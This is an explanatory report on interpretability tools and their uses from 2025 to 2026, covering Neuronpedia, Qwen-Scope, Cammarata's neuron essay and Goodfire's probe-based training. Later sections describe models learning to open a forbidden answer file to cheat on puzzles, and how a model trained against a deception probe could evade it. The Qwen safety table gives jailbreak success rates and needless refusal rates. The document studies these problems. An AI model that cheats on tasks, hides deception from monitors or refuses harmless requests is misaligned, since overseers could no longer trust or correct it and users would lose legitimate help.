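The new suite focuses much more on chat models than the first one did. McDougall and colleagues took the dictionaries for each base model and trained them further on the chat version's own answers to users' prompts, which makes them better suited to studying refusals and jailbreaks. The researchers' list of open problems includes fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones, and both safety testers and attackers look for new jailbreaks.

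Google DeepMind had already made basic SAE research a lower priority after disappointing tests, but the team still hoped others would find the suite useful. The company cites studies that used the first Gemma Scope to examine hallucinations, uncover information that a model had learned not to reveal, and train safer models. McDougall and colleagues evaluated reconstruction and how easy the features were to interpret, but left it to others to find practical tasks on which the new SAEs could compete with simpler methods.

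### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small. He soon turned it into a role-playing game in which players guessed what a neuron responded to and a language model scored their guesses. Lin (2025) recalled in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

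Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. He rebuilt the site for researchers with guidance from Joseph Bloom, who had published the dictionaries for GPT-2 small. *Announcing Neuronpedia* reported that the site had more than 600,000 feature pages, each with example texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the labels, which the announcement described as "not currently amazing". The API opened in March 2024, nine months before Goodfire's Ember. Neuronpedia calls it the world's first interpretability API, although Goodfire made almost the same claim for Ember.

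On 31 March 2025, Lin published the site's code and more than four terabytes of data on 11 models. Anyone could then run a private copy and load their own model and dictionaries. Lin hoped outside researchers would add functions his small team had no time to build. He also mentioned applications, including a prototype for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) that the team had made with a few changes to the steering page.

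Circuit tracing brought Neuronpedia more users. About two weeks after its release, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported that visitors had generated almost 5,000 graphs and that API use had reached a record 100,000 calls a day. Researchers could request a higher usage limit for free.

The graphs also showed a weakness in labelling a feature mainly by the text that activates it. Neuronpedia's old method labelled one feature "citation numbers", even when a much stronger language model wrote the label. A new method that also used the following token correctly labelled it "say 8". For another feature, the old method gave a mixture of places, politics and code, while the new one gave "cities". Shorter labels may miss patterns across long passages, but Lin had not found an example.

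By November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 43 models, including several Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its dictionaries and other tools came from companies such as Google DeepMind, Alibaba, OpenAI and Goodfire, from universities, and from individuals. The site listed Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters.

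A shared site like this saves researchers from repeating the work behind a published dictionary. Google DeepMind paid to train Gemma Scope once, and Neuronpedia generated labels and examples once. Later studies can use the dictionaries, labels and examples for free, as AxBench and the probing study did.

### Anthropic's newer tools

Many researchers had lost faith in feature dictionaries by 2026. In September, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* noted that different teams had obtained different features from the same model, that features that seemed precise had turned out to be vague, and that simpler methods usually worked at least as well for practical tasks. Researchers had stopped looking for one technique that would explain everything and had gone back to trying many.

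Anthropic released natural language autoencoders through Neuronpedia in 2026, and the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced them on 17 May. The site presents them as a way to translate a model's internal thoughts into text. The name suggests that they encode an activation as a written description, whereas an SAE encodes it as a list of feature strengths. A researcher could then read a passage of text instead of looking up dozens of labels. However, a fluent description could still be wrong, and readers may be less likely to question it than a list of numbered features.

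The Jacobian lens followed on 10 July. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly, so the lens presumably relates activations to their effects later in the model. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic say it reveals a "global workspace" in language models, a term from cognitive science for a shared store of information that many mental processes can use. HeadVis came out between these two releases. It is a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of attention that each pick out a particular kind of earlier token.

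Other people soon built on this work, and by October an improved version of the Jacobian lens had been announced on the blog. However, outsiders can use these tools only on open-weight models. Neuronpedia displays attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic made for its own research, but visitors cannot make new ones because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

### Who supplies the tools

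The code is open, but the supply of tools still depends on a few organisations. The largest suites of dictionaries come from laboratories that can afford petabytes of storage, and a laboratory may decide not to make one for its next model. Individuals can fill some of the gap. For example, the researcher David Chanin, not Google, supplied the Gemma 4 SAEs on Neuronpedia, along with SAEs for Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3. Cooperation also helps. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research shared their work on circuit tracing, and four teams split the training and comparison of eleven types of transcoder. EleutherAI also published training software for people with modest hardware.

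Neuronpedia does most of the hosting described here, with money from a few funders. One of them, Anthropic, is an AI company whose research the site promotes. If Neuronpedia closed, users would lose free computing and familiar web addresses. They would still be better off than Ember's customers were, because they could run the public code themselves and load the exported data.

Most of the files are on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download. Circuit-tracer fetches both the model and its transcoders from there by name. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 there, and Hugging Face also hosts Neuronpedia's copies of natural language autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. New fees or restrictions on Hugging Face would affect many of these tools at once. Users who already have the files could keep working, and another host could offer copies where the licences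 allow.

### Reading the neurons directly

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argued that dictionaries might not be necessary for much of this work. He had helped persuade the field that single neurons were a poor guide to what a model computes, and he said in the essay that he had been wrong. He was a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the neuron for cat faces and car fronts famous. In 2023, he led an OpenAI project that used language models to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and it succeeded with only 1.7% of them.

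Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to dobermanns' faces or snail shells, the Hindustan Times reported. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars and that they have the V shape in common.

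Cammarata believes that most neurons with several apparent meanings developed by what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model came to respond to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the essay at length on his blog thezvi, included a more surprising example. A neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata expected an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, he found words beginning with "pr".

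Superposition predicts the opposite pattern, in which a network combines unrelated concepts because they rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, a careful observer can often work out what a neuron does without an SAE to separate its meanings. He also argues that understanding accumulates, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. Mapping a whole network might therefore be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception.

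His main evidence is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and called the two sides poles. He estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% had two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He reported similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but left the details to a companion paper.

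The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and use different standards of success, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress, as Mowshowitz pointed out. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is fairer. Working with modern AI tools, Cammarata found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Chance could shift that figure by about four percentage points either way, but the definition of "one meaning" matters more. An observer who is allowed to label a neuron "V shapes" and ignore offshoots and weak activity will find many more neurons with a single meaning than someone who requires a label to predict everything the neuron does.

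IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning. In his view, the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubted that explanations of individual neurons could ever guarantee a complete picture of a model. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when active together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's label would reveal this.

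Others were far more enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that a real solution to interpretability could let developers switch off deception and monitor models as they run. He added that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about neurons but wrong about the implications. The findings have not been peer reviewed, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has a commercial interest in the idea that people can understand neural networks.

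On 9 November, Neuronpedia published data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. The site had started with neurons in 2023 and was now returning to them on a much larger scale. The explanations so far cover at most 15% of the neurons, but labeling the rest might not cost much. At the $200 per million that Paulo and colleagues gave for SAE features, basic labels for all 8.6 million neurons would cost about $1,700. Labels that meet Cammarata's standard would probably cost more, since his examples took some investigation.

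Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets its neurons, so a developer that releases an open-weight model can withhold an SAE but not the neurons. If Cammarata's claim holds up in further tests, releasing the weights would already disclose much of what an SAE would show. Auditors would then depend less on the developer's willingness to train one, and withholding an SAE would slow attackers less.

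However, the claim is about reading a model, and neurons may be no better than SAE features for controlling one. In AxBench, choosing the features that best detected a concept did not improve steering. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour would still have to compare using a neuron with using a steering vector or fine-tuning, neither of which requires explaining neurons.

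## April 2026: Qwen-Scope and features used in training

On 30 April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope, a suite of SAEs that it had also used in training models. The tools described so far were used to interpret finished models or steer them while they ran. The May paper on Qwen-Scope is the most detailed public test of whether feature dictionaries help developers improve a model. Features helped the team reduce specific faults, but the effects on general ability were small and mixed.

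### What Alibaba released

The suite covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. The larger has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The suite contains 544 SAEs in 14 groups, each with one SAE for every layer of a model. Each SAE has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. Anyone can download the SAEs, under terms that forbid harmful uses.

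All of the SAEs read the residual stream, so they cannot replace an MLP in an attribution graph as a transcoder can. The team trained them on base models, except for the 27-billion-parameter model, which is a chat model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers some of the missing chat models, with SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models.

According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained the SAEs on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' own pretraining data. OpenAI had used 40 billion tokens for its GPT-4 SAE, so each Qwen SAE took fairly little compute to train. Outsiders can't repeat the training exactly because the data are private. In May, Neuronpedia added an SAE for one layer of the 27-billion-parameter model. Visitors can browse its features there but can't run the model on their own text.

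### Redundant benchmarks and toxic text

Developers test a model on many benchmarks during training, and some of the questions add little information. *Qwen-Scope* gives the example of two mathematics problems, one about the percentage of thread spools that are blue and one about the percentage of socks that are red. A model that can solve one can almost certainly solve the other.

The usual way to measure this redundancy is to run many models on the whole benchmark and find out how few questions would have ranked them in the same order. The Qwen team wanted an estimate that did not require all those runs. It recorded which features were active at the last token of each question and calculated

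redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

where N is the number of questions, F is the number of different features that the whole benchmark activates, and cₙ is the average share of those features that n randomly chosen questions activate. Suppose the thread and sock problems were a complete benchmark, and each activated three features, two of them shared. There would be four features in total. One question would cover 75% of them and both would cover 100%, so the redundancy would be (0.75 + 1) / 4, or 0.44. If the questions shared no features, it would be (0.5 + 1) / 6, or 0.25.

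The team compared this estimate with the expensive measure on 17 benchmarks, using 26 versions of its models from different pretraining stages and mixtures. The two measures ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. The team also used features to measure how much one benchmark covers another. MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63% of the features that the school problems in GSM8K activated, while GSM8K activated only 10% of MATH's. The team concluded that a developer who already uses MATH could drop GSM8K and lose little.

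This could save a developer a lot of computing. However, the team did not try a simpler estimate, such as one based on the questions' wording or on raw activations, so it is unclear how much the SAEs contributed.

The same problem affects the team's classifier for toxic text. For each of 13 languages, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and looked for features that were active in many more of the toxic ones. The classifier then labelled a new text as toxic if any of a handful of these features was active on any token. In English, it had an F1 score above 0.90 at the best layer of both models tested. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic.) The classifier kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of the labelled texts. Features found in English also worked well on Russian and French, but much less well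 on Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

The team says one advantage of the method is that it needs no training beyond the SAE. It still needs labelled texts, and a developer could quickly train an ordinary probe on the same texts. The team did not report how well such a probe would perform. In the tests on Gemma 2, ordinary probes usually matched or beat SAE features, so there is no strong reason to expect the SAE classifier to perform better here. It is easier to check, though, because each decision comes from a particular feature on a particular token.

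### Choosing safety training data

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of harmful and harmless requests with suitable answers. These examples may miss unusual kinds of harm, so the Qwen team used features to look for the gaps. It ran examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, through an SAE for Qwen3-8B and listed the features that none of them activated. The team used a language model to select the safety-relevant features by their labels. It then used other language models to write new requests based on each label, including disguised versions like those in jailbreaks, and answers that refused or helped as appropriate. The team kept a request only if it activated the intended feature.

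By the team's measure, these examples activated 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of synthetic examples written without targets did. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus different sets of safety examples.

| Safety examples added | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Safety accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
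| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% | 79.0% |
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% | 73.7% |
| 40,000 from WildJailbreak | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% | 76.1% |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% | 82.6% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% | 74.5% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 chosen by feature | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% | 77.0% |

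Safety accuracy averages the share of harmful prompts on which the attack failed and the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. It was 77.75% with feature-chosen examples, compared with 72.00% with random synthetic ones. The whole gain came from harmless prompts, where the refusal rate fell by 15.5 percentage points, while the attack success rate rose by four. The attack and refusal rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test with about 200 prompts of each kind. In a test of that size, the rise in successful attacks could easily be chance, but the fall in needless refusals probably isn't.

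The result is useful because a model that refuses a third of harmless requests would annoy users, and developers might respond by weakening its safeguards. But the result does not show that features made the model harder to attack.

Alibaba Cloud advertised about 15 times better training-data efficiency than traditional synthesis. The figure probably comes from comparing 8,000 examples with the 120,000 that gave similar accuracy. But accuracy was lower with 40,000 examples than with 8,000, so any such multiple depends heavily on which results one compares.

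The comparison with random synthetic data also doesn't isolate the contribution of the SAE features. Their labels supplied a long list of specific topics to write about, and a language model could have produced such a list without an SAE. To isolate the features' contribution, the team would have had to compare its method with synthetic data based on an equally detailed list from another source.

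### Training against unwanted language switching

In rare cases, multilingual models insert words from the wrong language, such as a Chinese phrase in an English answer. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to prevent this because the training answers show only what the model should write. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, developed a remedy at Alibaba before the release of Qwen-Scope, and *Qwen-Scope* presents it as a main example of what SAEs can do in training.

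Deng and colleagues first looked for features that were much more active on Chinese than on other languages. When an answer switched unexpectedly to Chinese, the Chinese feature's value before the sparsity rule was applied rose over the tokens just before the switch. Subtracting the feature's direction at that point made a switch less likely, while subtracting an English feature had little effect. But the subtraction had to be large to work well, and it would add computation every time the model ran.

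They therefore added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of Σₛ max(0, rₛ − mₛ)

The sum covers the chosen Chinese features, and the average covers the training tokens in every other language. For each feature s, rₛ is its reading on a token and mₛ is its usual reading in that token's language. If a Chinese feature's usual reading on Thai text is −1, a Thai token with a reading of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the penalty, and one with a reading of −2 adds nothing. Using zero in place of the usual reading would have left some abnormally high readings unpenalized, and it worked less well in most of the tests. After training, the model can run without the SAE.

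The table gives the percentage of answers that switched unexpectedly to Chinese after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples. One alternative was further reinforcement learning with a reward for using the right language, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done for its R1 model. Another was a simple penalty on the probability of tokens from the unwanted language, which needs no SAE.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Language reward | Token penalty | Feature penalty |
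|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74% | 0.74% | 0.67% | 0.42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.96% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16% | 0.52% | 0.42% | 0.28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.66% |

(The language-reward figure for Qwen3 8B is doubtful. Deng and colleagues also describe it as a fall of 14%, which would give about 0.83%.)

The feature penalty did best on every model, and across all three languages tested it cut switching by more than half in 23 of 30 cases. On Qwen3 1.7B, unwanted Korean disappeared from the test answers. The advantage over the token penalty varied a lot. On Qwen3 8B, the feature penalty prevented only about four more switches to Chinese per 10,000 answers than the token penalty did. It did much better on Korean, cutting switching from 0.43% to 0.07%, while the token penalty cut it to 0.23%. Model size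 alone doesn't explain the weaker Chinese result on the 8B model, because the method worked about equally well on the two Gemma models.

The feature penalty fixed a rare fault, but it also modestly improved some general skills and modestly weakened others. Deng and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, testing models fine-tuned on a smaller set of 110,000 examples. Qwen3 8B gained 2.4 points on programming but lost 2.1 on multilingual MMLU and 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama gained on MMLU and programming but lost on logic and mathematics. The token penalty and the language reward had similarly mixed results.

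A model trained to keep a feature's activation low might learn to produce the same behaviour in a way that the SAE does not detect. Deng and colleagues would have detected this because they counted foreign characters in the model's answers.

For this study, Deng and colleagues trained their own SAEs for Qwen3 but used public dictionaries for the other models, Gemma Scope for Gemma and Llama Scope for Llama. Alibaba's researchers could therefore test a training method on two competitors' models without first building dictionaries for them. The study later appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, but nobody outside the group seems to have published a replication. The five-model test in *Qwen-Scope* consists of the same experiments.

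Feature directions can also shape fine-tuning without a penalty. *Qwen-Scope* cites concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method removes chosen concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning to influence how the model later behaves on prompts unlike its training data.

### Bad examples for reinforcement learning

The Qwen team used a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The team first tried steering the model towards better answers to give it more good examples to learn from, but this failed. Steering alone could not produce correct answers to problems with several precise steps. It also risked making the text less natural, and the model might then have learned to write that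 way. The team published no figures for this attempt.

It then used steering to produce bad answers in which the model endlessly repeats the same text. This fault is so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning almost never has an example to penalise.

To find the responsible features, the team took answers stuck in a loop and compared feature activations on each repeated token at its first and last appearance. Since the token was the same, features that had become much stronger probably reflected the loop rather than the token. Turning these features up made normal answers repetitive, and turning them down reduced repetition in answers prone to it.

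The same features were active during harmless repetition, such as copying a user's question when asked, so a penalty like the one on Chinese features might have damaged that useful skill. Instead, the team steered one answer in every group towards repetition and did not steer the others. The steered answer was likely to get a low score, so the model learned to avoid that kind of repetition.

The team tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion, 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, measuring repetition on about 10,000 prompts kept out of training. In all three models, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning, which reduced it only modestly. The team did not try a source of repetitive answers that takes less compute, such as a steering vector calculated from looping and normal text.

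The largest change in general ability was on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages. Scores rose from 46.8% to 52.4% on the smallest model, from 70.1% to 72.4% on the middle one and from 76.6% to 82.4% on the largest, while ordinary reinforcement learning changed them by about a point or less. The models may have become better at mathematics, or they may have got stuck less often before finishing an answer, which would have let them use an ability they already had. Scores for following precise instructions fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points on all three models, and the team did not claim a general gain in ability.

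The team explained the failure and the later success by saying that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones" and that unnatural text does no harm in an example that the model is learning to avoid. The first point may hold because steering adds the same direction at every token. This is enough to keep a model repeating itself, but a calculation needs different content at each step, and one mistake can ruin it.

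If that is the reason, how well steering works depends more on how simple a behaviour is than on whether it is good or bad. Refusing a harmful request is desirable, for example, and O'Brien and colleagues had induced refusal in Phi-3 Mini with a single feature, though this made the model much worse at mathematics. Steering would then be most useful to people who want to switch a simple behaviour on or off, whether to protect a model or to attack it, and of little direct use to developers who want a model to reason better.

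### Looking for gains in general ability

Developers can avoid the problem by using features to choose what a model learns from, and leaving the model to write its own answers. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, tried this with a public dictionary. They used a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for Gemma 3 12B to choose 100 training examples for two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each feature's importance was

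importance = average strength × length of its direction / variability

where variability is the entropy of the feature's strengths when it is active. The method favours features that are common, strong and consistent in a dataset. Swift and Psounis took the four most important ones, added a fifth at random for variety, and chose the examples that expressed these five most strongly at their last token.

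On Qwen3, a language model judge preferred the resulting model's answers to reference answers 13.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% for 100 random examples and 12.2% for the full dataset. But two existing data selection methods that don't use an SAE reached 14.8% and 15.6%, and the full dataset still scored best on a set of standard benchmarks. On Llama, every method won less than 1% of comparisons. The feature method led the next best by 0.95% to 0.55%, a difference of about one win on a 300-prompt test. It also picked the same four main features for both datasets, so it may be responding to something common to most instruction data rather than to what makes each dataset useful.

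The best evidence of a gain in ability comes from *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The Tsinghua University researchers used features to choose and order about 103,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. They had a small model attempt each problem, then calculated how training on its attempts would push the model along each feature direction. If two problems would push it in nearly the same way, they dropped the one with the weaker effect. They kept the problems that the small model always failed, since a better model should eventually learn to solve them.

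This left about 43% of the problems. The researchers grouped them by the features they activated and ordered each group from easy to hard, using a difficulty estimator trained on 3,000 labelled problems. Each training batch came mostly from one group, with a few problems from another.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 52.6% on six mathematics tests, up from 49.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, and reached a fixed target in 42% fewer training steps. The same choice and order of problems raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 60.0% to 61.9%. Jing and colleagues also made the comparison that *Qwen-Scope* lacks, repeating parts of their method with the model's raw activations and gradients in place of SAE features. On the smaller model, these gave less than half of the improvement that features did. Choosing problems with raw gradients gave 50.8%, compared with 52.4% for features, and ordering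 and grouping the full dataset with raw activations gave 50.3%, compared with 52.5%.

The gain on the larger model is less certain. One of the six tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and two more correct answers on it account for over half of the rise in the average. Without that test, the gain is about 0.9 points. An existing method based on raw activations averaged 61.4% on the larger model, only half a point below the feature method. All the results are for mathematics, where software can check an answer, and the advantage might be smaller on tasks that are harder to score.

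Jing and colleagues trained their own SAEs instead of using Qwen-Scope. They trained them on one layer each of two small models, with 1.5 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and reused the results for the larger model. Once the SAE was trained, running all the problems through it took about an hour on one GPU. A developer with the same goal would need a small open-weight model and the published method, but not a large laboratory's SAE for the model it wants to improve.

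## 2026: Goodfire's training and monitoring products

In February 2026, the month it withdrew Ember, Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists B Capital as the lead investor, with other investors including Salesforce Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt. Ember had steered models that were already trained, but Goodfire now wanted to control what models learn during training and to sell that capability to the organisations that build them.

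### Intentional design

Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, explained the plan in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. In ordinary training, he argued, developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, with little control over what it learns along the way. Under "intentional design", they would inspect what each training example is about to teach the model and choose which parts to accept.

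McGrath's example is a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire combines an SAE with the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each number in an activation changed slightly. The score of a feature s is

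scoreₛ = average over tokens of fₛ(dₛ · g)

where fₛ is the feature's strength, dₛ is its direction and g is the gradient. A feature with a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 with the gradient contributes 0.6 at that token. In the pirate text, the affected features also included one for encouraging language and one for phrases that begin with "So", neither of which has much to do with mathematics.

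A user could then ask for a model that doesn't talk like a pirate, and software would find the matching features by their labels and stop training from strengthening them. McGrath also imagines a language model making this choice for every training example, guided by a written set of principles.

McGrath says that simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails to block the lesson, because the data still reward pirate talk and the model finds another way to represent it. He reports that Goodfire has methods that training has not got around so far, but the essay doesn't describe them. He also concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem more simply, for example by generating mathematics texts in plain English, and that Goodfire can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours. A developer who trusted a wrong label would also block the wrong lesson.

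*Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, covers Predictive Data Debugging, a related Goodfire method for predicting, before training begins, what a model will learn from a dataset. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said the company had repeated this work at the scale of Kimi K3 and GLM, two of the most capable open-weight models.

### Features as Rewards

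*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed public test of these ideas, an attempt to make a chatbot state fewer falsehoods. Checking a mathematics answer takes little computation, but checking every claim in a long answer about history or law can require a strong language model and many web searches. Goodfire wanted to replace most of that checking with signals from inside the chatbot's model. Despite the paper's title, the method uses probes and needs no feature dictionary.

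The chat version of Gemma 3 12B first writes long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picks out the checkable claims and searches the web to decide which ones are hallucinations. Goodfire uses these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One locates each claim in the text, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.

When that probability is high, Gemma receives a separate prompt about the claim. It must keep, retract or correct the claim and write a suitable reply. Gemini grades a sample of these replies, and Goodfire trains two more probes to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. During reinforcement learning, these probes take over from Gemini, and each reply earns

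reward = legibility × relevance × p

where p is the probe's estimate that the reply properly deals with the false claim. A copy of the original Gemma scores legibility and relevance by reading the text. Because the three scores are multiplied, a reply that pleases the probe but makes no sense earns almost nothing. Training also aims for a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions, since otherwise the model might settle for retractions, which are easier.

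After training, the system writes 32 replies to each suspicious claim, takes a majority vote on whether to retract or correct it, and uses the highest-scoring reply of the winning type. It can insert this reply into the answer while Gemma is still writing. Gemma then continues from text that includes an admission of error, and makes fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than with the original model. They again used Gemini and web search to identify false claims. Of every 100 hallucinations the original model made, training prevented 10, inserting replies prevented another 35 later in the answers, and the replies themselves resolved a net 13.

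| Setup in the tests by Prasad and colleagues | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Trained model, with replies kept outside the answer | 31% |
| Original model, with probes and replies inserted in the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and replies inserted in the answer | 58% |

Goodfire overstated the role of training when it said in its funding announcement that it had used "interpretability-informed training" to halve hallucinations. The original model achieved roughly half of the full reduction with the probes and inserted replies alone, and a customer who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction.

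With replies inserted, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinations, but the probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations. The system corrected 22% of those it caught, retracted 36%, and failed to deal with the other 42%.

Training barely changed scores on most standard benchmarks, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. With replies inserted, the number fell to 59. In rare cases, repeated or severe interventions made the rest of an answer degenerate.

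The claim that the method costs a ninetieth as much as a language model judge comes from an estimate for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues calculated that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, while they spent about $3,818 computing the rewards. They didn't run the Gemini version, so it's unknown whether it would have produced a better model. The $3,818 also appears to exclude the cost of the Gemini labels needed to train the probes, a one-off expense that matters less the longer training runs.

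Gemma itself is a much cheaper judge. To test it, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma rate 256 of its own replies to each hallucination on a scale from 1 to 10. Choosing replies by those ratings did nearly 15 percentage points worse than choosing them with the probes. This is good evidence that Gemma's activations hold information about its errors that its written ratings don't, though the comparison covered only choosing among finished replies, not training.

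All of these figures come from Goodfire, where the paper's seven authors worked, and neither the paper nor the company's announcements cite an outside replication. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it made could have raised the score. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand and put the graded answers online. Gemma's weights are also public, so an outside group with enough computing power could attempt a replication.

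### Training against a monitor

Google DeepMind's tests on Gemma 2 had shown that probes are among the best monitors that use little compute. Critics of intentional design fear that developers will make these monitors unreliable by training models against them.

If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a probe detects deception, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest. It can also earn the same reward by staying deceptive while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects the deception.

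Some people in AI safety call this "the Most Forbidden Technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the objection to McGrath's essay. Its author thought that choosing among the parts of a gradient seemed structurally different from penalising bad thoughts, but didn't know whether the difference was enough. One commenter argued that it would be enough only if developers could correctly interpret every part, and that because they can't, the pressure would move into the parts nobody understands. Another compared the proposal to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

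McGrath accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail in the way critics describe. *Features as Rewards* guards against this by having a frozen copy of the original model read each reply from the model in training, and running the reward probes on the copy's activations. Training doesn't change the copy, so the model can earn more reward only by writing different text. It could still learn to write text that misleads the copy, so Prasad and colleagues also rewarded legibility and relevance.

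Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes still worked after training. They used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 replies, once with the trained model's own activations and once with the original model's. The success rates were essentially equal. This supports Goodfire, but it comes from a single training run, and they say that further training might change the result. The test was also mild. Nothing in the training rewarded Gemma for hallucinating, so there was little pressure on it to keep doing so undetected.

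A harder test came in November 2026, with a task in which models could gain by cheating. Booth described the work in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, an article for TIME magazine. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which is an investor in Goodfire. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Models with ordinary training learned to open it almost every time. When Goodfire used a probe to penalise cheating, the rate fell to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess puzzles, where the model with ordinary training cheated 99% of the time and the model trained with the penalty cheated less than 1% of the time.

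*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the technical account. Goodfire trained the probe on activations from the moment a model began to use a tool, using some examples that led to permitted actions and others that led to forbidden ones. Discarding attempts that involved cheating did not reliably stop a model from learning to cheat, so the probe added something that a filter on behaviour did not.

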